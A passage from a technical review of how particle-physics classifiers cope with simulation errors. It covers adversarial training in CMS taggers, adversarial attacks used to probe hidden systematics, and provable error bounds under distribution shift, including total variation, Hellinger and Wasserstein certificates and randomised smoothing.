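Half of the training steps use unmodified jets. The other half use attacked jets, with an added penalty when the network's predictions for the original and attacked versions differ. For both methods, De Moor chose the largest budget that did not reduce accuracy on unmodified jets.

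In simulation, both versions matched the nominal transformer on unmodified jets and did better under FGSM, NGM and R-NGM attacks. R-NGM training gave the best results overall. De Moor also checked for *gradient masking*, in which training makes the gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. He attacked the adversarially trained networks with examples built against the nominal one, and they still did better than it did. But all of these attacks take a single step, so a PGD attack with the same budget might do more damage.

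CMS has used this approach in two taggers. RobustParT is a Particle Transformer trained with an early version of NGM. UParT, the Unified Particle Transformer, uses R-NGM and also identifies jets from strange quarks and tau leptons. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares both with older taggers on simulated jets. The columns give the share of b-jets accepted at thresholds that let through 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of other jets.

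| Tagger | Adversarial training | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 82.8% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| ParticleNet | No | 85.8% | 70.6% | 51.2% |
| RobustParT | Yes | 81.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| UParT, first version | Yes | 85.4% | 71.8% | 56.5% |
| UParT, second version | Yes | 85.9% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

RobustParT accepts fewer b-jets than ParticleNet at the 1% and 0.1% thresholds, although De Moor found nominally trained transformers more accurate than ParticleNet. RobustParT's early form of adversarial training may have reduced its accuracy, but the taggers also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't show whether it did. The gains in the second version of UParT likewise come from a larger network and twice as much training data, among other changes. De Moor's comparison of UParT with and without adversarial training isolates the effect better, and it shows no loss of accuracy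 on unmodified jets.

Adversarial training was meant to reduce the corrections needed for real data, but De Moor reports that RobustParT's measured scale factors showed "no significant improvement" over those of ParticleNet. He suggests that the gain in robustness may be too small compared with the simulation's errors. Alternatively, adversarial training may have helped but only enough to offset the transformer design's greater sensitivity, since Greif found that the gap between simulation and data grew when ATLAS moved to transformers. Comparing scale factors for the same transformer with and without adversarial training would distinguish these explanations.

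For UParT, De Moor had such a pair of networks but no scale factors yet. In 2022 collisions that produced an electron, a muon and jets, the R-NGM version agreed better with the data than the nominal version at both low and high scores. It also agreed better than ParticleNet, though by a smaller margin at low scores. De Moor calls these results preliminary. Unlike the earlier tests, they come from events rich in b-jets, so they are more relevant to the tagger's efficiency.

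In the December 2024 thesis, De Moor was still waiting for UParT's calibration to show whether this advantage would carry over to the scale factors. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, credits UParT's adversarial training with a significant gain in robustness to simulation errors, but the scale factors it presents are ParticleNet's. Sarkar (2026), in *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*, repeats the claim and supports it with UParT's performance in simulation, again without a calibration. These reports don't show that adversarial training has brought scale factors closer to one or reduced their uncertainties. The evidence for UParT is better robustness to simulated attacks and better agreement with recorded data in one preliminary comparison.

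De Moor also notes that the method cannot address errors in the kinds of particles a jet contains. Bad modelling of hadronisation could cause such errors, and slightly changing the measurements of simulated particles cannot reproduce them. He also questions his choice of budget, because the largest budget that leaves nominal accuracy intact need not match the size of the simulator's errors. He suggests basing it on the errors in important features such as the impact parameter.

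### Comparison of the four training methods

Physicists often call invariance training "adversarial training" too. Abouabid and colleagues, for example, use the term for DeepAK8-MD, a CMS tagger trained not to depend on the jet's mass. The table lists the two methods separately. Its error rates are for the two-feature example without an offset, where the nominal classifier misclassifies 7.9% of inputs.

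| Method | Information needed | Shifts addressed | Cost in nominal accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Uncertain settings and a distribution for each | Settings varied in training | Grows with the range (12.0% error for s = 2) | Low average error over the sampled settings, but only a weak limit at any one setting |
| Invariance training | Events simulated at known values of the settings | Settings that the adversary tries to predict | Can be large (15.9% error if exactly invariant to any offset on b) | Same error at every covered setting if the scores within each class are exactly invariant, which training achieves only approximately |
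| Parameterised classifier | Events simulated at known values, plus deployment data that share one setting | Settings given to the classifier as inputs | None in principle if the setting is correct (7.9% error) | Valid confidence intervals in large samples if some setting matches the instrument and the score histograms are right |
| Adversarial training | A budget for each feature and the gradient of the loss | Small changes to the features from any cause, but not different kinds of particles | Depends on the budget (15.9% error for a budget of 2 on b, no visible loss for UParT) | None from training alone; an upper limit on the robust error requires a certified defence |

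## Can adversarial tests find simulation errors that standard checks miss?

Physicists don't rely on a classifier until they have compared simulated events with recorded ones. If the events agree, physicists usually assume that the classifier will perform as it did in simulation. Several studies have tested this assumption by attacking a trained classifier with altered events that still pass the comparison. The attacks show that a harmful simulation error could go unnoticed, but not that real simulations contain one. They also don't reliably measure how much harm such an error would do.

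### The standard check and its blind spots

Physicists run the check in a *control region*, a part of the data where they expect little signal. The events that matter for the result form the *signal region*, which they usually keep hidden until the analysis is final so that they cannot tune the analysis towards a desired answer. In the control region, they compare simulated and recorded events by the histogram of each feature, the linear correlation of each pair of features and, often, the classifier's scores. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) note in *Shapes are not enough* that physicists rarely compare anything else, apart from a few two-dimensional distributions.

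Such a check can miss a relation among three or more features. Suppose an input has three features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simulation, the product of the three is +1 for 90% of positives and −1 for 90% of negatives, so a classifier that uses the product errs on 10% of inputs. In the recorded data, the three features are independent and the same classifier errs on 50%. Yet every histogram is the same in both cases, and every pairwise correlation is zero. With 30 features, physicists can look at 30 histograms and 435 correlations, but there are 4,060 groups of three features and many more groups of four or more.

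The other weakness is that a control region contains almost no signal, so agreement there is little evidence that the simulated signal is right.

Comparing histograms alone would be a much weaker check. Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, replaced some of an event's features with values drawn independently from the histograms of the whole dataset. They repeated this for each event until the network's prediction changed or they had made 100 attempts. The histograms stayed nearly the same, but the correlations between the replaced features shrank towards zero. Anyone who compared correlations would notice this, so a more demanding test has to preserve the correlations too.

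### A learned perturbation that passes the check

Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagined a demon that alters collision events before they are recorded, in ways that confuse a classifier but are hard to notice. Their classifiers distinguished jets produced by Z bosons (the signal) from ordinary jets. One network received the momentum and direction of up to 64 constituents per jet, about 200 numbers, and reached an AUC of 0.88. Another received four summary quantities, including the jet's mass, and reached 0.79.

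Nachman and Shimmin began with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, and applied it only to signal jets. This reduced the discovery significance of both classifiers by about 30%. The significance is the expected signal divided by the square root of the expected background, S/√B. But they considered this attack too artificial, because it left the background unchanged and did not constrain the quantities that physicists check.

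They therefore trained another network, g, to play the demon. It takes any jet J and returns an altered jet g(J), without being told whether J is signal or background. It can change each constituent's momentum by up to 2% and its angles by up to 0.02, but it cannot add or split particles. For signal jets, training rewards g when the classifier f mistakes the altered jet for background. For background jets, training minimises

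λ₀ (f(J) − f(g(J)))² + Σᵢ λᵢ (Oᵢ(J) − Oᵢ(g(J)))²,

where the Oᵢ are the jet's mass and momentum. The background should therefore look the same in everything that physicists would compare.

In a study by Nachman and Shimmin, altered background jets passed a realistic check. The altered jets served as mock data and were compared with unaltered ones in a control region, the range of scores expected to contain less than 10% of the signal. The two sets agreed well, with χ² values of 14.7 for the classifier's score (14 degrees of freedom), 25.0 for the momentum and 37.8 for the mass (40 degrees of freedom each). In the signal region, however, the significance at the planned threshold was about 25% lower than expected. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the experiment would need about 1.8 times as much data to make up for the loss.

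The altered signal jets had a visibly distorted mass distribution, which went unnoticed only because the control region contained so few of them. The study therefore shows the weakness of control regions at least as much as the risk of leaving correlations untested.

The network with four summary quantities lost only about 15%, partly because g had to preserve the mass, on which that network relies heavily. Despite its larger loss, the detailed network would still improve the significance more. Before the attack, the best thresholds improved the significance by factors of about 2.5 for the detailed network and 1.5 for the simple one. Reducing these by 25% and 15% gives about 1.9 and 1.3. When Nachman and Shimmin stopped training the detailed network early, at the accuracy of the simple one, the attack had almost no effect. Stein and colleagues later found the same pattern with FGSM.

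### CONSERVAttack

Physicists can check only the distribution of many events, since nobody knows what an individual event should have looked like. Nachman and Shimmin's limits on each jet were thus stricter than the check requires, and they suggested constraining whole datasets instead. Bechtle and colleagues do this in an attack called CONSERVAttack. It works as follows:

1. For each event, find the direction in which changing each feature raises the classifier's loss.
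2. List candidate changes of various sizes in that direction.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much it would alter the feature's histogram over the whole dataset and the matrix of pairwise correlations. Choose the candidate with the smallest weighted sum of the two, or make no change if every candidate exceeds a set limit.
4. Leave alone any event whose predicted label has changed, and repeat the procedure ten times for the rest.

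One event can move a long way if others compensate for it in the histogram, because no limit based on the detector's resolution applies to individual events.

The researchers measure success by the *fooling ratio*, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. The ratio averaged 0.89 for ten networks tested on simulated Higgs events with 30 features. It averaged 0.675 for networks that use 87 features to separate jets in top-quark events from jets in events with two W bosons.

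To measure the disturbance to the histograms, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. It stayed below 0.02 in nine of the ten Higgs runs and averaged 0.045 for the jets. For the correlation matrices C, they used

Δ_F = ‖C_adv − C_clean‖ / ‖C_clean‖,

where ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This was below 0.2 for the Higgs events and averaged 0.182 for the jets.

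Bechtle and colleagues judge these changes small by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that no threshold translates the two measures into statistical significance. A formal test over all 3,741 pairs of features would probably detect the attack, unless physicists allowed for some systematic uncertainty in the correlations. A correlation matrix for 87 features has 87 ones on its diagonal, so its norm is at least 9.3. By the definition above, a Δ_F of 0.182 then means that a typical correlation changed by at least 0.02, while chance shifts a weak correlation by about 0.01 in a sample of 10,000 events.

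A variant of the attack applied the constraints only in a control region, defined by a cut on the estimated mass of the Higgs candidate, and let events elsewhere change freely. The fooling ratio was nearly 0.8 overall and close to 1 in the signal region. The high ratio in the signal region is unsurprising, since almost any classifier fails if its inputs can change without limit.

Another variant replaces the linear correlation with the distance correlation, which is zero only if two features are independent. With the same small number of events, this attack was noticeably less successful than the linear version. The distance correlation still compares features two at a time, so it would miss the three-feature relation in the example above.

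### Defences and a test on recorded collisions

To test the defences, Bechtle and colleagues mostly used attacks built against other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They reasoned that a simulation error would not depend on the weights of a classifier later trained on the simulation. These attacks still changed about 70% of predictions on the Higgs events. Adversarial training reduced this to about 20% on average, or 15% using only the best of the ten training rounds in each run.

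Their other defence is a *detector network* trained to distinguish altered events from unaltered ones. After they removed the events it flagged, the fooling ratio was between 5% and 8%. The detector's success shows that the altered events differ from normal ones in ways that histograms and correlations don't reveal. But it learned from examples of this attack and may not detect other kinds of error.

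The researchers then took detectors trained only on simulated jets and applied them to collisions that CMS recorded in 2012. Even at strict thresholds, the detectors classed about 80% of recorded events as unaltered, nearly the same as for simulated events, although the results varied more between detectors. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that adversarial-looking events probably can't by themselves explain why classifiers do worse on real data. This test is the study's only direct evidence about real simulation errors, and it showed no sign of errors that resemble adversarial changes. Because the recorded events had no labels, the test could not measure how often the jet classifier was wrong.

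Several of the ten detectors flagged the same unaltered simulated events more often than chance would predict if every event were equally likely to be flagged. The researchers take this as evidence that some normal events resemble adversarial ones. However, some events are harder to classify than others in almost any task, which would produce the same excess.

### Perturbations capped by the detector's resolution

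Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, set a much tighter limit on each event. They assign feature i an uncertainty σᵢ proportional to its value, based on the resolution of a typical detector. For the first two tasks in the table below, σᵢ is 2% for transverse momenta, 0.1% for angles and 0.5% for impact parameters. No feature may move by more than 3σᵢ. Within these limits, a version of PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, searches for the changes that maximise

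classification loss − λ₁ χ² − λ₂ ⟨(Δᵢ/σᵢ)²⟩.

Here χ² measures the change in the histograms, Δᵢ is the change to feature i, and the angle brackets denote an average over features and events. The researchers intend the last term to prevent one-sided shifts, but it penalises large upward and downward changes equally, so only the histogram term discourages moving all events in the same direction.

The tests used three networks on simulated events. The first network separates top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs using 12 features of the whole event. The second separates quark jets from gluon jets, and the third separates events with more than 60 GeV of missing transverse energy from those with less.

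| Task | Network | AUC, nominal events | AUC, perturbed events | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark or W-boson pairs | Fully connected, about 7,000 parameters | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.027 ± 0.001 |
| Quark or gluon jets | Graph network, about 100,000 | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.012 ± 0.003 |
| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | Transformer, about 400,000 | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.010 ± 0.004 |

The fooling ratios were 2–3%, and most of the changed predictions were for events near the decision threshold. The smallest network lost the most. Flek and colleagues suggest that it depends on a few dominant features, while the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks. The networks also differ in their tasks and inputs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the design.

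Simple selections with fixed cuts lost at most 0.008 in signal efficiency. The comparison favors them because the attack followed the networks' gradients. The selection for quark and gluon jets also had little accuracy to lose, since it accepted 57% of signal jets and 51% of background jets.

Flek and colleagues propose the following workflow for estimating a hidden uncertainty:

1. Train the classifier on nominal events and measure its performance.
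2. Choose the limits from the detector's known resolution, without tuning them to maximise the damage, and generate perturbed events.
3. Check that the histograms and correlations agree within statistical errors. Train an auxiliary classifier of the same design to distinguish perturbed from nominal events, and require an AUC compatible with 0.5.
4. Run the original classifier on the perturbed events and take its loss of efficiency or AUC as the estimate.

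An attack that lowers the original classifier's AUC cannot pass the third step perfectly for both signal and background, because the AUC could not change if perturbed and nominal events were indistinguishable within each class. A drop of 0.027 implies that an ideal auxiliary classifier would have an AUC of at least 0.507 for at least one of the two classes. Flek and colleagues report an auxiliary AUC of 0.495 ± 0.002 for signal events in the top-quark task. Either the background accounts for much of the drop, or their auxiliary classifier missed a difference that affects the original classifier's output.

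Training on nominal and perturbed events together removed the measurable drop in AUC in all three tasks. But the perturbed test events came from attacks on the original networks, and a new attack on the retrained networks might lower AUC more. Several entries in the paper's reference list have placeholder identifiers, and the entry for INFERNO lists an author who did not write that paper.

### Do the constraints explain the different fooling ratios?

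CONSERVAttack changed 89% of predictions on the Higgs task, while the attack with resolution limits changed 2–3%. Both studies define this percentage, the fooling ratio, in the same way, so the definition does not explain the difference.

The one-feature example shows that a limit on individual movements can produce a difference of this size. If every correctly classified input moves from x to −x, the histogram of all inputs stays exactly the same, because the two classes mirror each other and equally many inputs cross the threshold in each direction. With no limit on distance, these moves change 84.1% of the predictions and make the classifier wrong about every input. If no input can move by more than 0.2, only those within 0.1 of the threshold can move to −x, so 2.5% of the predictions change and the error rate rises from 15.9% to 18.4%.

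This exchange works because the histogram pools both classes, and CONSERVAttack also constrains the dataset as a whole. Where one class dominates, fewer exchanges are possible. This may partly explain why the control-region variant had a noticeably lower fooling ratio in the control region, where background events are more common.

*MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) tests an adversarial attack on DeepJet, the CMS tagger. The attack weighs the size of each change, relative to the feature's uncertainty, against the resulting fall in the predicted class's score. The researchers varied only a common scale for the uncertainties. The AUC was 0.932 without an attack, 0.887 at a scale of 0.0003 and 0.752 at a scale of 1. The scale has no physical meaning, because the researchers did not estimate the uncertainty of each of the 600 or so inputs. Still, the same network can appear robust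 or fragile depending on how far the attack may move its inputs.

The constraints are therefore a sufficient explanation and probably the main one. Confirming this would require running CONSERVAttack on one network with and without the resolution limits, because the existing studies also differ in their tasks, features, networks and search methods. Even the two tasks involving top quarks and W bosons differ, since one uses the constituents of jets and the other uses summaries of whole events.

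### From an attack to an uncertainty

The attack that researchers find may do less damage than the worst allowed change, because their search may miss the worst one. If the real simulation error is among the allowed changes, it can't do more damage than the worst one either, but it could do more or less damage than the attack. Nachman and Shimmin accept this, writing that a successful attack "only provides a lower bound for the upper bound".

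CONSERVAttack and the attack with resolution limits can overstate the damage from a real simulation error, because they use the true label of every event to decide which way to push it, and a simulation error is not aimed in this way. In the one-feature example, suppose all inputs within 0.1 of the threshold switch sides, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly. Now 4.8% of the predictions change, almost twice as many as before. But the error rate rises only from 15.9% to 16.1% because corrections offset most of the new mistakes, so a fooling ratio is a poor substitute for a change in the error rate.

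A simulation error can still depend on the class, since a generator may, for example, model jets from bottom quarks worse than other jets. But Stein's objection to FGSM applies here too, because such an error is unlikely to push every event in the direction that harms a particular network. Nachman and Shimmin's map is closer to a real error because it applies the same rule to signal and background jets, without receiving their labels. However, they used the labels and the classifier to train it, so it was still deliberately chosen from many possible maps to harm the classifier.

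MiniFool attacks whichever class the network predicts, so it doesn't need the true label and can also be used on recorded events. Flek, Janik and colleagues applied it to seven candidate tau neutrinos from IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice. One candidate's prediction changed at an uncertainty of 10% in the recorded light signals. The other six changed only at around 100%, which measurements rule out. In simulation, the predictions for events wrongly classed as tau neutrinos usually changed at about 10% or less, while those for true tau neutrinos needed much more. The single fragile candidate is consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events, though one event is weak evidence. Here the attack helps identify doubtful predictions rather than errors in the simulation.

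Keeping a perturbation within the detector's resolution limits doesn't by itself make it realistic. The resolution describes random errors that the simulation already includes, whereas the changes made in an adversarial attack are deliberate.

Nachman and Shimmin answer these objections by arguing that physicists have no complete model of the uncertainty in so many dimensions and so cannot dismiss the perturbations as unphysical. They add that repeated failures to attack a network would lend some support to ignoring errors of this kind. Bechtle and colleagues instead treat the fooling ratio as an estimate of the upper bound on a network's vulnerability. They would add no uncertainty if the ratio left after applying the detector network is within the known physical uncertainties and the detector network flags similar shares of recorded and simulated events. Otherwise, they say physicists should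 look for a missing source of error and consider an extra uncertainty if they find none. This rule can fail in either direction, since a stronger attack might exceed the estimate and the real error might be far below it.

Flek, Jungs and colleagues call their result a conservative estimate and "an envelope within the assumed uncertainty model", not a guaranteed bias in nature. This fairly describes what the attack explores, but the search may miss the worst change and so underestimate the envelope's width. Like a two-point variation, the drop in AUC has no probability attached, so it is not a standard deviation. It is more useful for comparing classifiers under the same attack, or for deciding which combinations of features to check against recorded data.

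## What can be proved if deployment stays within a stated distance of the simulation?

Attacks such as CONSERVAttack find harmful changes but don't put an upper limit on the harm. Developers can prove a limit if they assume that the deployment distribution Q lies within a stated distance r, the radius, of the nominal simulation's distribution P. The uncertainty set is then a *ball* containing every distribution within that radius of P, whether or not any simulator setting produces it. The proofs are sound and some are simple, but a radius large enough to be credible often gives a limit too high to be useful, and developers can rarely measure how large the radius should be.

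### Total variation, Hellinger and Wasserstein distance

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event A. With z standing for an input and its label, and p and q for the densities of P and Q,

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

It is also the smallest share of the data that one would have to replace to turn P into Q. The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the densities:

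H(P, Q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(z) − √q(z))² dz ).

Both range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Neither accounts for how far apart two different inputs are.

The *Wasserstein distance* does. Imagine pairing each simulated input x with a deployment input x′ so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That average is

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of E[d(x, x′)],

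where d measures the distance between two inputs. This version is called Wasserstein-1. Most certificates forbid pairs with different labels by making their distance infinite.

The table applies these distances to four changes in the one-feature example, where the classifier has an error rate of 15.9% in simulation.

| Change in deployment | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein-1 | Actual error |
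|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input rises by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 18.8% |
| Noise grows from 1 to 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25.2% |
| A fault makes 1% of inputs read 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 10 | 16.2% |
| Positives fall from half to a tenth of inputs | 0.40 | 0.32 | Infinite | 15.9% |

Total variation and Hellinger distance are small when few inputs change, however much they change, while Wasserstein distance is small when every input moves slightly. The difference grows with the number of features. If 10,000 independent features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total variation and Hellinger distances are both practically 1. The Wasserstein distance is 10 if d is the straight-line distance, and 0.1 if d is the largest change in any feature.

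### The simplest certificate

Let A be the set of all pairs (x, y) that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is err_P in simulation and err_Q in deployment. By the definition of total variation, these two probabilities differ by at most TV(P, Q), so

err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P, Q).

This inequality holds for any classifier and any kind of shift, including changes in class shares. For the widened noise, it gives an upper limit of 35.2% on the error, and the actual error is 25.2%. No tighter limit can be proved from the simulation error and the distance alone, because the shift might only replace correctly classified inputs with misclassified ones.

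The bound adds the full distance to the error rate in simulation, which is a serious drawback when failures must be rare. If a classifier errs once in a million inputs in simulation, a total variation distance of 0.001 allows it to err about a thousand times as often in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves a related result for forecasts of extreme risk scores. It mixes much higher scores into an exponential distribution, at a rate of two in N. With N equal to a million, the score exceeded once in a million draws can rise from 13.8 to at least 23.8. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions and their Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference, both stay below 0.00005.

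### The Hellinger bound for black-box classifiers

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar certificate with the Hellinger distance. The certificate requires a loss with a known maximum, such as the error rate, and a random sample from P. It holds for any network, whatever its size or design.

The argument for the error rate is geometric:

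1. Treat √p and √q as vectors. Each has length 1, because a density integrates to 1.
2. The cosine of the angle between them is ∫ √p √q dz, which equals 1 − H².
3. Split √p into a part on the misclassified pairs and a part on the correctly classified ones. The first part has squared length err_P, so √p makes an angle of arcsin √err_P with the space of vectors that have no misclassified part.
4. Moving from √p to √q can increase that angle by at most the angle between the two vectors.

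For every Q within Hellinger distance r, therefore,

err_Q ≤ sin²( arcsin √err_P + arccos(1 − r²) ),

provided that r² ≤ 1 − √err_P. Weber and colleagues write the bound differently and derive it from a determinant, but the two forms are equivalent. Some values are:

| Error in simulation | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% |
| 15.9% | 21.4% | 27.4% | 40.9% | 55.2% |

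These limits apply both to a threshold on one number and to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, and for language models on two text datasets. They replaced the exact error with confidence limits from the test sample, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence. They describe these as the first useful certificates of this kind at ImageNet's scale. But a Hellinger radius of 0.1 covers an offset of only 0.28 in the one-feature example, and only 0.028 in each feature when there are 100 independent features.

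The bound can be exact. In one test by Weber and colleagues, the colour of a handwritten digit indicates its class in training, and the colours are reversed in the test data. A classifier that relies entirely on colour makes no errors in training and gets every reversed digit wrong. If 10% of deployment digits have reversed colours, its error is 10%, which equals the bound. For ordinary changes in class shares, they found a clear gap between the certificate and the measured errors, partly because the certificate must also cover much more harmful distributions within the stated distance.

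### An adversary with an average budget

A Wasserstein ball suits shifts in which many inputs move slightly, but it also contains distributions in which a few inputs move a long way. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, describe how an adversary would exploit this by moving only the correctly classified inputs nearest the threshold, which need to move least to be misclassified.

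Suppose inputs in the one-feature example may move by 0.5 on average while keeping their labels. Moving an input just across the threshold costs its distance from the threshold. The adversary therefore moves every correctly classified input within some distance t, where t uses up the budget:

∫₀ᵗ x φ(x − 1) dx = 0.5,

with φ the standard normal density. The solution is t ≈ 1.65, and the error rate becomes Φ(t − 1) ≈ 74%. When the adversary could move each input by at most 0.5, it raised the error to only 30.9%, because it could not transfer unused budget from one input to another.

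The widened noise lies inside this ball, at a distance of 0.40, yet the classifier's true error on it is 25.2%. Shrinking the ball until it only just includes the widened noise still gives an upper bound of 67.5% on the error. The adversary needs to move the data by an average of just 0.016 to produce an error of 25.2%, and by 0.18 to produce 50%. Therefore, no Wasserstein-1 ball around this simulation that includes the widened noise can guarantee that the classifier does better than a coin toss.

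### Computing the worst case in a Wasserstein ball

For a neural network, nobody can list the inputs by their distance from the decision boundary. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this by charging the adversary a price γ for movement instead of giving it a fixed budget. If c(x′, x) is the cost of moving x to x′, the worst average loss in the ball equals

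min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + E_P[ max_{x′} ( ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ c(x′, x) ) ] }.

In the one-feature example, where the loss is the error rate and the penalty on a move is proportional to its distance, the best penalty is 0.61 per unit of distance. An error is worth 1 to the adversary, so it makes any move with a penalty below 1, which means any move shorter than about 1.65. The expression again gives 74%. Any other penalty gives a valid but looser upper limit, so developers don't need to find the best one.

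They do need to find the inner maximum, which is generally intractable for a network. Sinha and colleagues make it tractable by using a smooth loss, smooth activation functions and a high price. With the squared distance as the cost, the loss minus the price then has a single peak around each input, and gradient ascent can find it. Training works as follows:

1. Take a training example and climb to the peak, which gives a perturbed input.
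2. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on that perturbed input.
3. After training, average the peak values over the sample, then add γr and a term for sampling error.

With high probability, the result bounds the average loss in deployment for every distribution within the stated distance of the simulation, but it bounds the error rate only indirectly. With the usual logarithmic loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, so an average loss of 0.2 would limit the error rate to 29%.

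Sinha and colleagues tested the certificate on synthetic data and on the MNIST handwritten digits. The certificate was close to the estimated worst-case loss near the level of robustness reached in training. Their plots leave out the sampling-error term, though, and on MNIST the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training examples. They warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. A high penalty for shifting the data corresponds to a small radius, and at large radii their method loses its guarantee and becomes an ordinary form of adversarial training.

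Weber and colleagues compared the Wasserstein and Hellinger certificates on small networks and synthetic data shifted by a fixed offset, where both distances have exact formulas. The Wasserstein certificate soon became useless as the offset grew, and loosened as networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network. This test favours the Hellinger certificate, however, because the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily when the offset is small.

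### Randomised smoothing

Another way to control a network's sensitivity is to add noise to its inputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f chooses most often across many copies of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added.

Two inputs that lie close together have overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the share of copies in each class can't change abruptly between them. If f assigns the leading class to at least a share p_A of the copies and every other class to at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every input within straight-line distance

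R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, R is 0.64. Developers estimate the shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a high probability that they choose. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these shares alone. The table gives their results on ImageNet. An input counts as certified if g classifies it correctly and R is at least the stated radius.

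| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows 100 pixel values to change by 25 brightness levels each, out of 255, or 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 levels each. Even at this small radius, only 37% of the images are certified. If deployment changed each simulated image by no more than the radius, accuracy in deployment would be at least 37%, apart from sampling error. But a real shift may change most images slightly and a few by much more than the radius.

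Kumar and colleagues extend the guarantee to such shifts by limiting the average movement. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and classifies the result. Suppose the best pairing of simulated and deployment inputs has an average distance of at most r. For a pair at distance d, the chances of a correct answer differ by at most the total variation distance between the two noise clouds, which for Gaussian noise is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. This function flattens as d grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance. The smoothed classifier's accuracy therefore falls by at most

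2Φ(r/2σ) − 1.

In the one-feature example, smoothing with noise of σ = 1.5 ensures that a shift within a radius of 0.5 adds at most 13.2 points of error. The smoothing noise itself raises the error in simulation from 15.9% to 29.0%, so the provable limit is 42.2%, compared with 74% for the original classifier. But under the widened noise, which is the case that actually occurs, the smoothed classifier errs on 31.9% of inputs and the original on 25.2%.

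Kumar and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by specifying the kind of change in advance, as one does when varying simulator settings. They define the distance between two images as the size of the colour change that turns one into the other, and add random colour changes instead of pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such classifier has a certified accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. It keeps a single randomly chosen colour channel, and rescaling that channel has no effect once the image is normalised. This makes the classifier invariant to colour shifts by construction, whereas invariance training makes a classifier only approximately invariant. The guarantee does not cover other changes, such as blur, because two images that differ in anything except colour are infinitely far apart under this distance.

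### Work since 2025

Recent papers have made Wasserstein certificates easier to compute and connected them to tools for verifying networks. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

average loss in deployment ≤ average loss in simulation + L × r.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) obtains L from a verifier that calculates a sound upper bound on the network's sensitivity. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives tractable certificates for deep networks, and the allowance in these certificates need not grow in proportion to the distance. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives guarantees that account for both a finite training sample and adversarial changes at test time. The method typically has to train against a larger budget than the one for which it guarantees robustness on new data.

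The assumptions have changed less. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) still assumes bounded data and a bounded loss with a finite L, though it says the bound on the data could probably be relaxed. The error rate has no finite L, because the error on an input jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which proposes a detector of machine-written text, handles this by treating inputs near the threshold separately. An input changes sides only if its score was within some margin η of the threshold or moved by more than η. If scores move by at most r on average, at most a share r/η of them can move by more than η. The error therefore rises by at most r/η plus the share of scores within the margin. This limit can be useful for a detector with few borderline scores, but in the one-feature example so many inputs lie near the threshold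 that it is still not useful at a radius of 0.5.

### Choosing the radius

All of these certificates take the radius as given. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, developers either prescribe the radius or supply an upper confidence limit on it from data. Prescribing a radius does not show that deployment stays within it.

Estimating the radius from data is hard when inputs have many features. Even a sample drawn from P itself lies at some Wasserstein distance from P, because it leaves gaps. *Concave Certificates* notes that for N samples with n features, this distance shrinks only as

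N^(−1/n).

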